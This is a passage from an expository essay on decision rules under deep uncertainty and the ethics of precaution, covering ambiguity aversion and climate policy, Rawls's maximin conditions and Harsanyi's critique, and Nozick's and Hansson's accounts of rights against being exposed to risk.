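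Expected utility and plain maximin are the two extremes of this rule. If C contains a single prior, the rule is expected utility. If C contains every possible prior, one of them puts all the probability on an option's worst state, so the option's lowest expected utility is its worst outcome, and the rule is plain maximin. The farmer choosing between millet and maize illustrates the cases in between. Both crops do worse as drought becomes more likely, so each has its lowest expected utility at the highest probability in the range. If the chance of drought is between 10% and 40%, maize has the higher minimum, 64 to millet's 46. If the range is 50% to 80%, where expected utility could not rank the crops, millet has the higher minimum, 42 to maize's 28. If the range is 0% to 100%, the minimums are 40 for millet and 10 for maize, as under plain maximin.

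But the low end of the range of probabilities then makes no difference to the choice. A farmer who thinks the chance of drought is anywhere between 1% and 80% plants the same crop as one who is sure it is 80%. Ellsberg had warned that going by the minimum expected payoff alone would "ignore entirely those probability judgments for which there is evidence", which is why he kept the best guess in his index.

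### Less pessimistic versions

Alpha-maxmin, developed from a proposal by Leonid Hurwicz, also counts the best case. An option's value is α times its lowest expected utility plus (1 − α) times its highest. If the chance of drought is between 50% and 80%, the expected utility of maize ranges from 28 to 55 and that of millet from 42 to 45. The farmer plants millet if α is above about 0.42 and maize below that, so moderate pessimism is enough to favor millet, the more cautious choice.

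The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, uses every prior in the set. Each prior m receives a weight p_m, according to how plausible it is, and the value of an option is

Σ p_m φ(EU_m)

where EU_m is the option's expected utility under that prior. The function φ rises ever more slowly, so an improvement counts for more under a pessimistic prior than under an optimistic one. Suppose that two equally credible forecasters put the chance of drought at 40% and 80%. The average is 60%, at which maize has the higher expected utility, 46 to 44. If φ is the logarithm, ranking by the formula amounts to comparing geometric means, which are 42.3 for maize and 44.0 for millet. The farmer therefore plants millet, although a single trusted forecast of 60% would have led to maize. The model also separates how uncertain people are, which the weights describe, from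 how much they mind, which depends on the curvature of φ. In maxmin expected utility, a wide set of priors can reflect either.

### Climate policy

Scientists have published many conflicting estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) gave equal weight to 20 published probability distributions of climate sensitivity and applied the smooth model to them, using the economist William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, DICE. They calculated the value of two fixed policies relative to business as usual, as a percentage of consumption.

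With no ambiguity aversion, a policy designed to hold carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level was worth 0.63%. With a coefficient of ambiguity aversion of 50, five times the figure Millner and colleagues took as representative, it was worth 0.76%. The value of a stricter policy, aiming at one and a half times the pre-industrial level, rose from about 0.09% to 0.25%. These effects are small and depend on DICE's assumption that 5°C of warming would cost only 6.5% of world output. Millner and colleagues also tried a steeper damage function by Martin Weitzman, which puts the cost at 25%. Cutting emissions then became far more valuable, and ambiguity aversion raised its value substantially at most levels of risk aversion. The argument from ambiguity therefore depends mostly on the possibility of catastrophic damage.

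Ambiguity aversion can also count against cutting emissions, because it generally favours the policy whose expected utility varies least from one model to another. Cutting emissions reduces this variation when the models differ on the damage from warming, since cuts help most where the damage is worst. But deeper cuts increase the variation when the models differ on the cost of the cuts.

KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) summarises a model by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang of how aversion to ambiguity changes the best cut in emissions. Without ambiguity, the best policy cuts emissions by 51.5% relative to business as usual. Aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity raises the cut to 56.9%, and aversion to ambiguity about economic damage raises it to 54.1%. Aversion to ambiguity about the cost of abatement lowers it to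 48.8%.

Ellsberg had already noted that his index would often favour familiar practices, even very risky ones, over innovations with ambiguous consequences. Ambiguity aversion by itself therefore favours the option people understand best, which may not be the one with the least danger of catastrophe.

### Rational or only common?

None of this shows that people *should* be averse to ambiguity. According to Nehring (2016), a theorem like Gilboa and Schmeidler's compactly redescribes a pattern of behaviour but cannot by itself explain it. Someone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if consulting the worst prior in a set, but whether that is a good way to choose depends on whether the axioms are good ones.

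Savage thought that axioms of choice are justified when people accept them on reflection. By that standard, ambiguity aversion does fairly well. Millner and colleagues point out that subjects often keep to Ellsberg's pattern even after experimenters explain that it conflicts with the sure-thing principle, whereas they tend to correct themselves in other well-known puzzles. Charness and colleagues had students discuss their bets in pairs. Students who were neutral about ambiguity tended to persuade partners who sought it or had no consistent pattern, but neutral and ambiguity-averse partners did not clearly persuade each other. Few students were averse to begin with, so this is weak evidence either way.

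*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Maize is the objectively rational crop when the chance of drought is known only to lie between 10% and 40%. When the range is 50% to 80%, millet is only subjectively rational. The farmer can defend planting it but cannot show that a neighbour who plants maize is wrong. Maxmin expected utility is therefore a reasonable basis for a personal decision, but a weaker one for a regulation that binds people who disagree.

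Charness and colleagues also describe a direct argument against paying to avoid ambiguity. Someone who does not want to bet on black can flip a coin and bet on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then half of two thirds, or one third, whatever the mix of black and yellow. That is the same as the chance for red, so paying extra for red would be a waste. The argument is sound, but a follower of Gilboa and Schmeidler can accept it, since their axioms allow for hedging. It applies only where people have two bets that offset each other in this way. In Ellsberg's version they could not choose the colour, and a government deciding on a single policy may have no such pair either.

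### Broken plans and unwanted news

A more serious difficulty arises when information comes in stages. Suppose someone following maxmin expected utility has chosen black or yellow over red or yellow, by 4 to 2. After the draw, but before the colour is revealed, a friend offers to say whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win, and if it isn't, the choice is effectively between red and black.

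The bettor updates each prior in the set in light of the news. If there are no black balls in the urn, a ball that is not yellow must be red. If all 60 are black, the chance that it is red is still one third. The lowest expected utility is therefore 2 for red and 0 for black, so the bettor now wants to swap. The bettor originally planned to hold black or yellow whatever happened, but has no reason to prefer that bet after either answer.

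A bettor who foresees this has a reason to refuse the news. Hearing it and then swapping is equivalent to holding red or yellow from the start, which lowers the minimum from 4 to 2, so the bettor would even pay the friend to keep quiet. By contrast, someone who maximises expected utility with a single prior never loses by accepting free information.

In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used results of this kind to argue that ambiguity aversion is irrational. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that the information still has value for an ambiguity-averse person, but that getting it means losing a commitment to the original plan, and the commitment may be worth more. People do sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves in advance, but a regulator usually wants to review a precaution as evidence comes in. A rule that can make the regulator avoid evidence is poorly suited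 to that.

Theorists can restore consistency by restricting how people plan and update. Millner and colleagues ran their climate model with two versions of the smooth model, only one of which keeps plans consistent. With the standard damage function the results were almost identical, so the problem may matter less in practice than in the urn example. But they evaluated fixed policies and did not model gradual learning, when reversals would be most likely.

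### Who chooses the priors?

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, a person's preferences determine the set of priors, so an observer who knew all those preferences could work out which priors were in the set. But a government needs the set in order to decide what to prefer, and the axioms do not determine which priors to admit.

Under maxmin, however, the decision can depend on which forecasts are included. If nine forecasters put the chance of drought at 50% and a tenth puts it at 70%, the farmer plants millet because of the tenth, and would plant maize without that forecast. Anyone who can add or exclude a sufficiently pessimistic forecast can therefore control the decision. The smooth model is less sensitive to a lone dissenter, who has a tenth of the weight if all ten forecasters count equally, but someone must choose the weights. Millner and colleagues weighted their 20 estimates equally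 "for the sake of argument". This again applies the principle of insufficient reason, this time to scientific studies instead of states of the world, and a group that published two similar estimates would count twice.

Lara Buchak gives worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known, so her approach does not depend on ambiguity. Writers who base precaution on deep uncertainty need a way to decide which priors are reasonable. Ellsberg said only that reasonable priors are those a person's information does not confidently rule out.

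### Peterson's impossibility results

In 2006 Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choice. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, restates Peterson's two main results and extends them to deep uncertainty.

The stricter rule that Peterson tested is to reject whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe and, if the chances are equal, to treat both as acceptable. Suppose that one policy carries a 3% chance of a disaster that kills a million people and a 1% chance of one that kills ten million, and that a second policy reverses these chances. Both have a 4% chance of catastrophe, so the rule permits either. But it is hard to deny that, other things being equal, a worse outcome should be less likely. That principle permits only the first policy, so it contradicts the rule. Stewart acknowledges that defenders of precaution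 can easily avoid the contradiction by dropping the clause about equal chances and using other considerations to break ties.

Peterson's other rule is weaker. It forbids an option only if it is *sufficiently* more likely to lead to catastrophe than the alternative, the catastrophes are equally bad, and neither chance is negligible. This conflicts with the idea that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify some extra danger. Stewart's version of that idea requires only one pair of options in which the more dangerous one is still acceptable. Even one such pair contradicts the rule, because the rule allows no exceptions. The result is useful mainly because it shows how absolute even a mild-looking rule is.

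Thomas Boyer-Kassem had objected that Peterson's proofs assume people can compare any two events by likelihood and any two outcomes by value. People often cannot make these comparisons in the cases where they want a precautionary principle. One of Stewart's examples is whether slowing AI research would help avert extinction or delay improvements in millions of lives. Stewart's proofs need neither assumption. One event counts as more likely than another only if it is more likely under every prior in the set, and options need only be classed as acceptable or unacceptable, without an overall ranking.

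This only partly closes off Boyer-Kassem's escape. When the priors differ on which option is more likely to end in catastrophe, the rules Stewart tests do not apply, so a principle confined to those cases is unaffected. But people often agree that one option makes a disaster more likely even when they cannot say how likely it is. A precautionary principle would be of little use if it did not apply when people agree in this way. Maxmin expected utility does apply, and it avoids the contradiction by allowing trade-offs. A more dangerous option can still have the higher minimum expected utility if its other benefits are large enough.

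Stewart suggests combining the two ways of thinking by first discarding any option that is not best under at least one prior, then choosing among the rest by maxmin expected utility. For the farmer with a range of 50% to 80%, the first step keeps both crops and the second selects millet. In the urn case, however, the rule can exclude a safe option. Suppose someone can choose a bet on black, a bet on yellow, or a sure prize with a utility of 1.9. Whatever the mix of balls, one of the bets has an expected utility of at least 2, so the sure prize is not best under any prior and the first step removes it. The person must then choose between two bets, either of which might have no chance of winning. Maxmin expected utility alone would select the sure prize, which most people would also consider the cautious choice. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and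 maximising expected utility afterwards. This protects safe options but again rules out trading any safety for other gains.

Defenders of precaution can accept that restriction if they apply precaution only where the potential gains hardly matter. In 1971, John Rawls made this one of his conditions for using maximin, when he asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

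## Rawls's three conditions for maximin, from 1971

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher Rawls asked what principles should govern the basic institutions of a society. He was not writing about pollution or endangered species. He used a thought experiment, the original position, in which people agree on those principles behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they are impartial because they know nothing of their personal characteristics or their social and historical circumstances.

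Rawls argued that people in the original position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and permits inequalities of wealth and power only if they benefit the worst off, a requirement he called the difference principle. The main alternative was to maximise the population's average utility. Rawls observed that a person would choose his two principles for a society in which an enemy will assign that person's place, so they are the maximin choice. But people in the original position have no reason to believe in such an enemy, so Rawls had to explain why they should be so cautious. Writers on precaution later borrowed his explanation.

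### The conditions and what each contributes

Rawls did not think maximin was a good general rule for choosing under uncertainty. He thought it plausible only in situations with three features, which he took from the economist William Fellner. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), they amount to this:

1. The chooser cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or can estimate it only very insecurely.
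2. The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Each condition makes up for something that maximin ignores or exaggerates. The rule ignores probabilities, so it wastes information wherever good estimates exist. It also ignores what an option offers above its worst outcome, which is harmless only if the chooser has little use for more. And it treats even a small difference between worst outcomes as decisive, which makes sense only if that difference matters a great deal.

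Suppose a cautious option guarantees 50, while a risky one yields g more than that if it goes well and l less if it goes badly. If the chance of its going badly is p, the risky option has the higher expected utility only when p is below g/(g + l). Maximin favours the cautious option in every row of this table:

| Situation | Cautious option | Risky option, good outcome | Risky option, bad outcome | Risky option has higher expected utility if p is below |
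|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 50 | 51 | −950 | 0.1% |
| p is known to be one in a million | 50 | 51 | −950 | 0.1% |
| The possible gain is large | 50 | 1,050 | −950 | 50% |
| The bad outcome is tolerable | 50 | 51 | 49 | 50% |

In the top row, taking the risk makes sense only for someone confident that the chance of disaster is under one in a thousand, and nobody has grounds for that confidence. When good records show that the chance is one in a million, refusing the risk means giving up a small but almost certain gain. When the possible gain is as large as the possible loss, someone might reasonably take the risk even with a one in three chance of disaster. When the worst outcome is a drop from 50 to 49, either choice is fine, so the rule hardly matters.

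The table also shows why Rawls said that the features "work most effectively in combination". A small gain and a terrible loss lower the threshold to 0.1%, and without reliable probabilities, nobody can show that the danger is below it. In 1971 he called maximin "a maxim, a rule of thumb" for special circumstances. He dropped that phrase from the revised edition but kept the warning about combination.

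Rawls's own numerical example is less helpful. One option yields between $500 and $800. Another could gain as much as $1,200 or lose $700, and the third could gain as much as $1,400 or lose $800. Maximin favours the first option, but so do minimax regret and the principle of insufficient reason, under which the first option averages $633 and the others $433 each. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer maximin to either of these rules.

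### Is the guaranteed minimum good enough?

Rawls argued that all three conditions hold to a high degree in the original position. The veil of ignorance leaves the parties no basis for assigning probabilities. His two principles of justice guarantee a satisfactory minimum, which nobody would want to jeopardise for greater wealth. The principle of average utility might permit serious infringements of liberty, perhaps even slavery, if the benefits to others were large enough.

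Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* argues that theorists who reason this way bring in complex solutions to problems their assumptions have already removed. This criticism is fair if the chooser cares nothing for further gains, because the risky option is then never better than the cautious one and sometimes far worse, so anyone would refuse it whatever the probabilities. But Rawls also allowed for a chooser who cares a little about further gains. With a gain of 1, as in the top row of the table, it still matters whether the chance of disaster is above or below 0.1%.

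Rawls later recast the condition on gains, requiring that the guaranteed level be quite satisfactory in itself. This is slightly different from caring little about gains above that level, since a patient with a mild chronic illness may find life satisfactory and still care a great deal about a cure. Rawls also came to think that maximin could be sensible when the conditions hold only in part. If the alternatives could end in something wholly intolerable and the guaranteed level is reasonably good, the probabilities need only be somewhat unreliable.

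Critics have objected that Rawls was vague about the satisfactory minimum. *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2013) argues that they misidentify it. On its account, the minimum is not a certain level of primary goods (Rawls's term for things such as income and liberty that people need whatever their aims), and the difference principle does not supply it. The article concludes that the maximin argument is more robust than most readers have recognised. Anyone who borrows the condition for precaution still has to say what the cautious option guarantees and why people should be content with it, and a figure for national income would not settle that.

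### Harsanyi's job offer

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s to defend average utility. In his version, someone choosing between social systems assumes an equal chance of being each member of society and maximises expected utility. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that Rawls had ruined a good idea by combining it with a bad decision rule.

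In his best-known example, a New Yorker has two job offers. One job is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and starts the next day, so taking it means flying there.

| | The plane crashes | The plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| Take the New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Take the Chicago job | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

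Under maximin, the New Yorker must take the poor job, however safe the flight and however good the other offer. Harsanyi added that people who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. If the poor job has a utility of 10, the excellent job in Chicago 100 and death −10,000, then the Chicago job has the higher expected utility as long as the chance of a crash is below about 0.9%. Scheduled flights are far safer than that.

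The example is decisive against maximin as a rule for everyday life, but Rawls had never recommended it for that, and he later agreed that using it that way would be irrational. The flight meets only his condition about unacceptable outcomes. Airlines have accident records, so the chance of a crash can be estimated, and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job.

Harsanyi also claimed, more broadly, that maximin gives reasonable advice only where it does about as well as maximising expected utility. In the top row of the earlier table, that depends on whether the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. Harsanyi thought that choosers cannot avoid taking a position on this, because their choices imply a probability even if they have none in mind. He argued that people who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or nearly one, and that nothing could justify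 so high a figure.

Savage and Friedman took a similar view of choice, and Ellsberg's urn counts against it. Following maximin also isn't the same as believing that the worst will happen. If one option does worst in a flood and another in a drought, someone following the rule judges the first by the flood and the second by the drought, even though nobody believes that both are certain.

Harsanyi's use of equal chances is easier to defend than the farmer's. Equal chances led to inconsistent advice for the farmer because drought can be split into mild and severe, but a society of n people divides naturally into n places, and giving each place the same weight also expresses impartiality. Rawls could reply that the people in the original position also do not know what kind of society they live in. They therefore cannot tell whether maximising average utility would lead it to enslave anyone, and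 those possibilities have no natural division. Most decisions about precaution also involve possibilities with no natural division.

### Fair shares and cautious choices

Other objections concern maximin as a rule for dividing things between people. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) imagined medical procedures that keep some patients barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else falls into poverty. A society that considered only its worst-off members would apparently have to adopt them. Harsanyi described a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. The difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who would gain a few more months of life.

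Rawls had raised a similar difficulty himself. In his example, one option yields either 0 or n, while the other yields either 1/n or 1. When n is 2, the second option is a reasonable choice. When n is a million, anyone following maximin turns down a chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth, which Rawls conceded would be irrational. He answered that such choices do not arise in a just society, where raising the prospects of the better off also tends to help the worst off. Arrow doubted this, pointing out that a government can easily cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He added that if everyone's fortunes did rise and fall together, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies.

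Rawls replied to Harsanyi's medical case by saying that maximin was meant for large-scale institutions, not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" because a health service dividing its budget between hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice. He was right that size makes no difference by itself, so a precaution is not a good candidate for maximin merely because it affects a whole country.

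These examples matter less for precaution than they seem to. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he offered reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. A regulator can therefore reject the difference principle and still accept the three conditions. In the antibiotic case, the doctor knows what the drug will do for each patient, so the case does not test a rule for acting without probabilities.

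### The charge of infinite risk aversion

Someone who is averse to risk will accept a lower average in return for less variation. Arrow showed that maximin is what remains when this aversion grows without limit. Suppose a person is equally likely to end up in any of several positions, with outcomes U₁, U₂ and so on, all positive. A risk-averse person might rank societies by

W = (Σ Uᵢ^(−a))^(−1/a)

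where a larger a means a stronger aversion to risk. The farmer's millet yields 40 in a drought and 50 in a wet year. If the two are equally likely, W for millet is 22.2 when a is 1, 37.8 when a is 5 and 39.98 when a is 20. As a approaches infinity, W approaches 40, the worst outcome. At any finite a the farmer would still accept some small cut in the worst harvest for a large enough improvement in the other. Only in the limit does the farmer refuse every such trade.

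The economist Richard Musgrave argued in 1974 that even when a great deal is at stake, people may well accept a lower guaranteed minimum in exchange for larger gains, and that they will choose maximin only if their aversion to risk is infinite. Hardly anyone is that averse to risk. Arrow also noted that the utilities in Harsanyi's theory already reflect how much people dislike risk. If losing one's freedom would be dreadful, it gets a very low utility, so no special rule is needed to take it seriously.

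In *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (Rawls, 1974), Rawls treated risk aversion "as a consequence, not as an assumption". The people in his original position are cautious because they know so little and could lose so much, not because they have an unusual dread of risk.

The charge also assumes probabilities that Rawls's first condition rules out. An infinitely risk-averse person would refuse any gain, however large, to avoid any chance, however small, of a lower minimum. A person can follow maximin when there are no reliable probabilities and still board a plane, because the risk of flying is known. Arrow recognised that the charge depends on whether all uncertainty can be expressed as probability, which he called a "recurrent and unresolved controversy". Savage held that it can, and those who agree with him will find the charge convincing, but readers who share Knight's opposing view need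 not accept it.

The reply is weaker under bounded uncertainty. In the top row of the earlier table, the cautious option is worth 50 and the risky one 51 or −950. Suppose experts cannot give an exact chance of disaster but can show that it lies between 0.02% and 0.05%. The whole range is below the 0.1% threshold, and even at the upper end the risky option has an expected utility of about 50.5. Not knowing the exact chance no longer justifies refusing it, and Musgrave's description fits someone who still does. If the range is 0.02% to 1%, the risky option's expected utility at the upper end is only about 41, and caution is defensible again. But the argument for caution now depends on the range as well as the worst outcome, so the appropriate rule is maxmin expected utility, not plain maximin. The infinite-aversion charge therefore fails only where the bounds are too wide to settle the choice,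 or where there are none.

### What people choose behind a veil

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer turned the original position into an experiment and described the results in a 1992 book. They put students in groups of five and asked each group to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income, before any member knew whether they would be rich or poor. The experimenters then assigned the members to income classes at random and paid them accordingly.

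The groups discussed four principles. Two were maximising the lowest income and maximising the average income, and the other two were compromises that maximised the average while either keeping every income above a floor set by the group or limiting the gap between rich and poor. Suppose one society has a lowest income of $12,000 and an average of $25,000, a second has $15,000 and $23,000, and a third has $18,000 and $19,000. Rawls's difference principle favours the third society, and Harsanyi's average utility favours the first if income stands in for utility. A group that sets a floor of $14,000 chooses the second.

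Nearly four in five groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a floor, and hardly any chose to make the floor as high as possible. Most participants evidently wanted protection against a very bad outcome, but once they had it, they cared about further gains. This counts against the idea that people behind a veil care little about gains above the minimum, at least where the minimum is an income.

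The experiments are weaker evidence against maximin in catastrophes. Participants risked nothing worse than a small payment, so the condition about unacceptable outcomes did not hold. The students were also choosing only how to distribute income, whereas Rawls later held that maximin mainly supports the basic liberties and lends little support to the difference principle. Still, the popular compromise suggests a different precautionary rule, in which a society rules out outcomes below some threshold and then maximizes benefits. The groups in the experiments had to bargain over where to set that threshold.

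### Elster on nuclear power

In 1983 Elster applied maximin to nuclear power. He argued that when people cannot assign probabilities, and the options have equally good best outcomes, it is rational to act as if the worst that can happen will happen. If everything goes well, nuclear and other power stations can supply the same electricity. But a reactor could also cause a disaster of unknown probability, so on this argument society should get its electricity some other way.

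The argument replaces Rawls's condition on gains with the condition that the options have equal best outcomes. It fits a theorem that Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz had published in 1972, which gives axioms under which a choice without probabilities depends only on the best and worst outcomes. If the best outcomes are equal, the choice depends only on the worst. But equal best outcomes do not guarantee that the cautious option sacrifices little. Suppose a reactor yields 10 in three states and 0 in a fourth, while the alternative yields 10 in one of those three states and 1 in every other state. Both have a best outcome of 10, and maximin favours the alternative because its worst outcome is 1 rather than 0, even though the reactor is far better in two of the four states.

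The example is also weaker now for other reasons. Engineers have several more decades of operating records, including the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, so the danger from reactors is much closer to a measurable risk than it was when Elster wrote. Air pollution from coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has. Coal also adds to climate change, which has a catastrophic worst case, so a country that replaced reactors with coal plants would still be exposed to catastrophe. Some dangers of nuclear power remain hard to quantify, such as the chance that a civilian programme will help a government build weapons. But Elster's argument works only if the alternatives have milder worst cases, and that is no longer a safe assumption for coal.

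In his comparison, Elster also treats society as a single chooser weighing its own gains and losses. People who live near a reactor bear more of the danger than most people who use its electricity, and they may never have agreed to it.

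## The right not to be exposed to risk and the exemption problem, from 1974

People who live near a reactor have a right not to be injured. It is less clear whether they have a right not to be endangered, since most of them will never be harmed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. He was defending natural rights, which people have whether or not a government recognises them. A theory of such rights plainly forbids breaking a stranger's arm, but it is unclear whether it forbids an act with a one in a million chance of doing so.

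Nozick considered a threshold at which an act would violate someone's rights, set by the expected harm (the probability multiplied by the severity). But in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so the threshold could hardly be higher than the harm of losing a penny. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one in a billion chance of death is an expected loss of one cent, so imposing that chance on someone would violate their rights.

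If people have an absolute right not to be exposed to any risk, however small, hardly anyone may do anything. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, where the toaster might start a fire that kills a neighbour. Smith puts the chance on the order of one in billions. Drivers impose much larger risks on everyone they pass.

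Raising the threshold would permit making toast, but someone would have to justify the new level. According to *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University project description, Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1990 that any such threshold would be vague, and that accepting rights against risk would create troublingly many rights. McKerlie, in *Rights and Risk* (1986), thought that Nozick's own argument could be answered. He worried more about cases where someone exposes many people to a small risk each.

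David McCarthy later adapted McKerlie's example. A landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond would give the only neighbour who shares it a one in a thousand chance of harm. Dumping it in a river would give each of a million people downstream a one in a million chance. If the threshold is one in 100,000, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights. Yet if the individual risks are independent, the chance that dumping it in the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The expected number of victims is a thousand times higher than with the pond.

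McKerlie concluded that the rights view "cannot handle risk in a satisfactory way", because it judges acts by individuals' claims and no individual downstream has much of a claim. Giving the right to the whole group would solve the problem but abandon the focus on individuals. The problem is worst for global catastrophes, which endanger everyone. If risks below one in 100,000 per person were allowed, an act with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive would be permitted, although it would cause 8,000 deaths in expectation.

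### Hansson's exemption problem

Hansson, whose dying lake example contrasted maximin with minimax regret, proposed a different starting point in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He held that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, rather than looking for a level at which the right begins. Such a right holds unless there is good enough reason to override it. He called the task of deciding what counts as good enough the exemption problem.

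In professional risk analysis, "risk" usually means expected harm, as Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. An analyst can add up the expected harm to everyone affected and compare it with the total benefit, so a large enough gain to one person makes up for a danger to another. If each person has a right against exposure, however, whoever creates the danger must justify it to each person exposed with a reason that applies to that person, and cannot simply cite a favourable total.

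Under Hansson's criterion, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The basic idea is reciprocity. Two neighbours who both drive endanger each other, but each is better off than if neither were allowed to drive. The risks they exchange need not be the same, since one person may benefit from a neighbour's dangerous workshop while the neighbour benefits from that person's lorry.

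Nozick had discussed a similar proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which people pool "normal" risks of death by allowing one another to impose them. Nozick pointed out that a child killed by one of these risks never gets to impose such risks on others. Hansson requires the system to be equitable in order to exclude arrangements in which some people mainly bear the danger while others mainly benefit.

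### A village road and a chemical plant

Suppose a village is far from the nearest hospital (all figures are invented). Without cars, each resident has a 20 in 100,000 chance each year of dying because treatment comes too late. With cars and ambulances, that chance falls to 5 in 100,000, but each resident now has a 4 in 100,000 chance of being hit and killed. Each resident's total risk drops from 20 to 9 in 100,000, so even those who never drive are safer. Hansson's criterion therefore permits driving, although it will eventually kill someone.

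Suppose that children who walk to school along the main road have a 30 in 100,000 chance of being killed by a car. Their total is 35, compared with 20 before, so the system works against them. The village's average risk may still have fallen, but the children have a valid complaint. A pavement and a lower speed limit could remedy it without a ban. If these cut the danger from cars to 6, the children's total is 11 and they too are better off.

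The industrial case is a chemical plant near a town of 10,000 people. The plant would give 9,900 of them a benefit of 10 each. The other 100, who live downwind, would each get a benefit of only 2 and face a 1% chance of an accident in which they would each lose 5,000, an expected loss of 50. The owners could also collect money from those who benefit most and pay each person downwind 58, in the same units.

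| | Each of 9,900 townspeople | Each of 100 people downwind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant, no payment | 10 | −48 | 9.42 |
| Plant, with payment | 9.41 | 10 | 9.42 |

An analyst who maximises average expected utility approves of the plant and is indifferent about the payment. Under Hansson's criterion, the plant is acceptable only with the payment, because otherwise the people downwind take on a danger so that others can profit. The payment means they gain about as much as anyone else.

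The owners might still have decided all this without asking them. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson added the condition that people exposed to a risk should have as much control over it as everyone in the same position can have without losing the benefits that justify it. This is weaker than a veto. If each of the 100 people could stop the plant alone, the paralysis that Nozick described would return for any project with many neighbours.

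One reason to give the people downwind a say is that the 1% is somebody's estimate. Hansson points out in the 2004 article that experts have been wrong before, and that laypeople may see the chance of expert error as a dominant part of the danger. He imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying that he knows it is unloaded. He could still reasonably refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. People need to be surer when they have more to lose, and the people downwind have more to lose than the analyst does.

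Hansson's criterion is hard to apply outside invented examples. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) argues that direct reciprocity does not cover pedestrians and cyclists who never drive, and that when different risks are traded against each other, it is hard to tell whether the exchange is fair. The village calculation worked only because every danger was a chance of death and somebody knew all the figures. Under deep uncertainty nobody could calculate these totals, although it might still be obvious who would benefit and who would bear the risk.

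### Paying for danger

Nozick listed three policies for a risky activity: prohibit it, permit it if the person responsible compensates those actually harmed, or permit it if that person compensates everyone put at risk. The last is the fairest in principle, but working out and collecting the payments would be enormously expensive. If people were owed one cent for a one in a billion chance of death, anyone making a slice of toast would have to pay each neighbour.

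Compensating only the victims is cheaper, but it requires knowing who they are. Hansson's 2004 article shows how easily this requirement can go unmet, using an example in which a thousand people are exposed to each of three chemicals and each chemical gives five people cancer.

| Chemical | Disease | Rate without exposure | Rate with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liver cancer | Almost 0% | 0.5% |
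| B | Leukaemia | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| C | Lung cancer | 10.0% | 10.5% |

Doctors can identify the victims of A, because almost nobody else gets that disease. With B there are about 15 patients, and nobody can tell which five the chemical made ill. A court could pay all 15 in full, which would cost three times the damage, or pay each a third, which would undercompensate the real victims. With C, statisticians could not distinguish the extra cases from chance variation, so they could not show that there were any victims.

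People killed by a risk cannot be compensated afterward. Nozick suggested a partial remedy, in which people could, while alive, sell a company the right to a sum payable if the risk killed them. A one in a million chance of $10 million would sell for at most $10. People might accept that in advance, but it would not make up for the loss to those who died. Even this arrangement fails in a global catastrophe, since there may be no company left to pay and no heirs to collect.

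Prohibition also burdens the people it restricts, and Nozick thought those who benefit from it sometimes owe them compensation. If a society forbids a person with epilepsy to drive, it should help pay for taxis, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life and this driver might never have hurt anyone. But he thought neighbours owe nothing to a manufacturer they stop from using an unusually dangerous process. Nozick admitted that this distinction depends on how one describes the activity. The manufacturer could describe using the process as earning a living, which is also ordinary and important.

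### Complaints before and after the event

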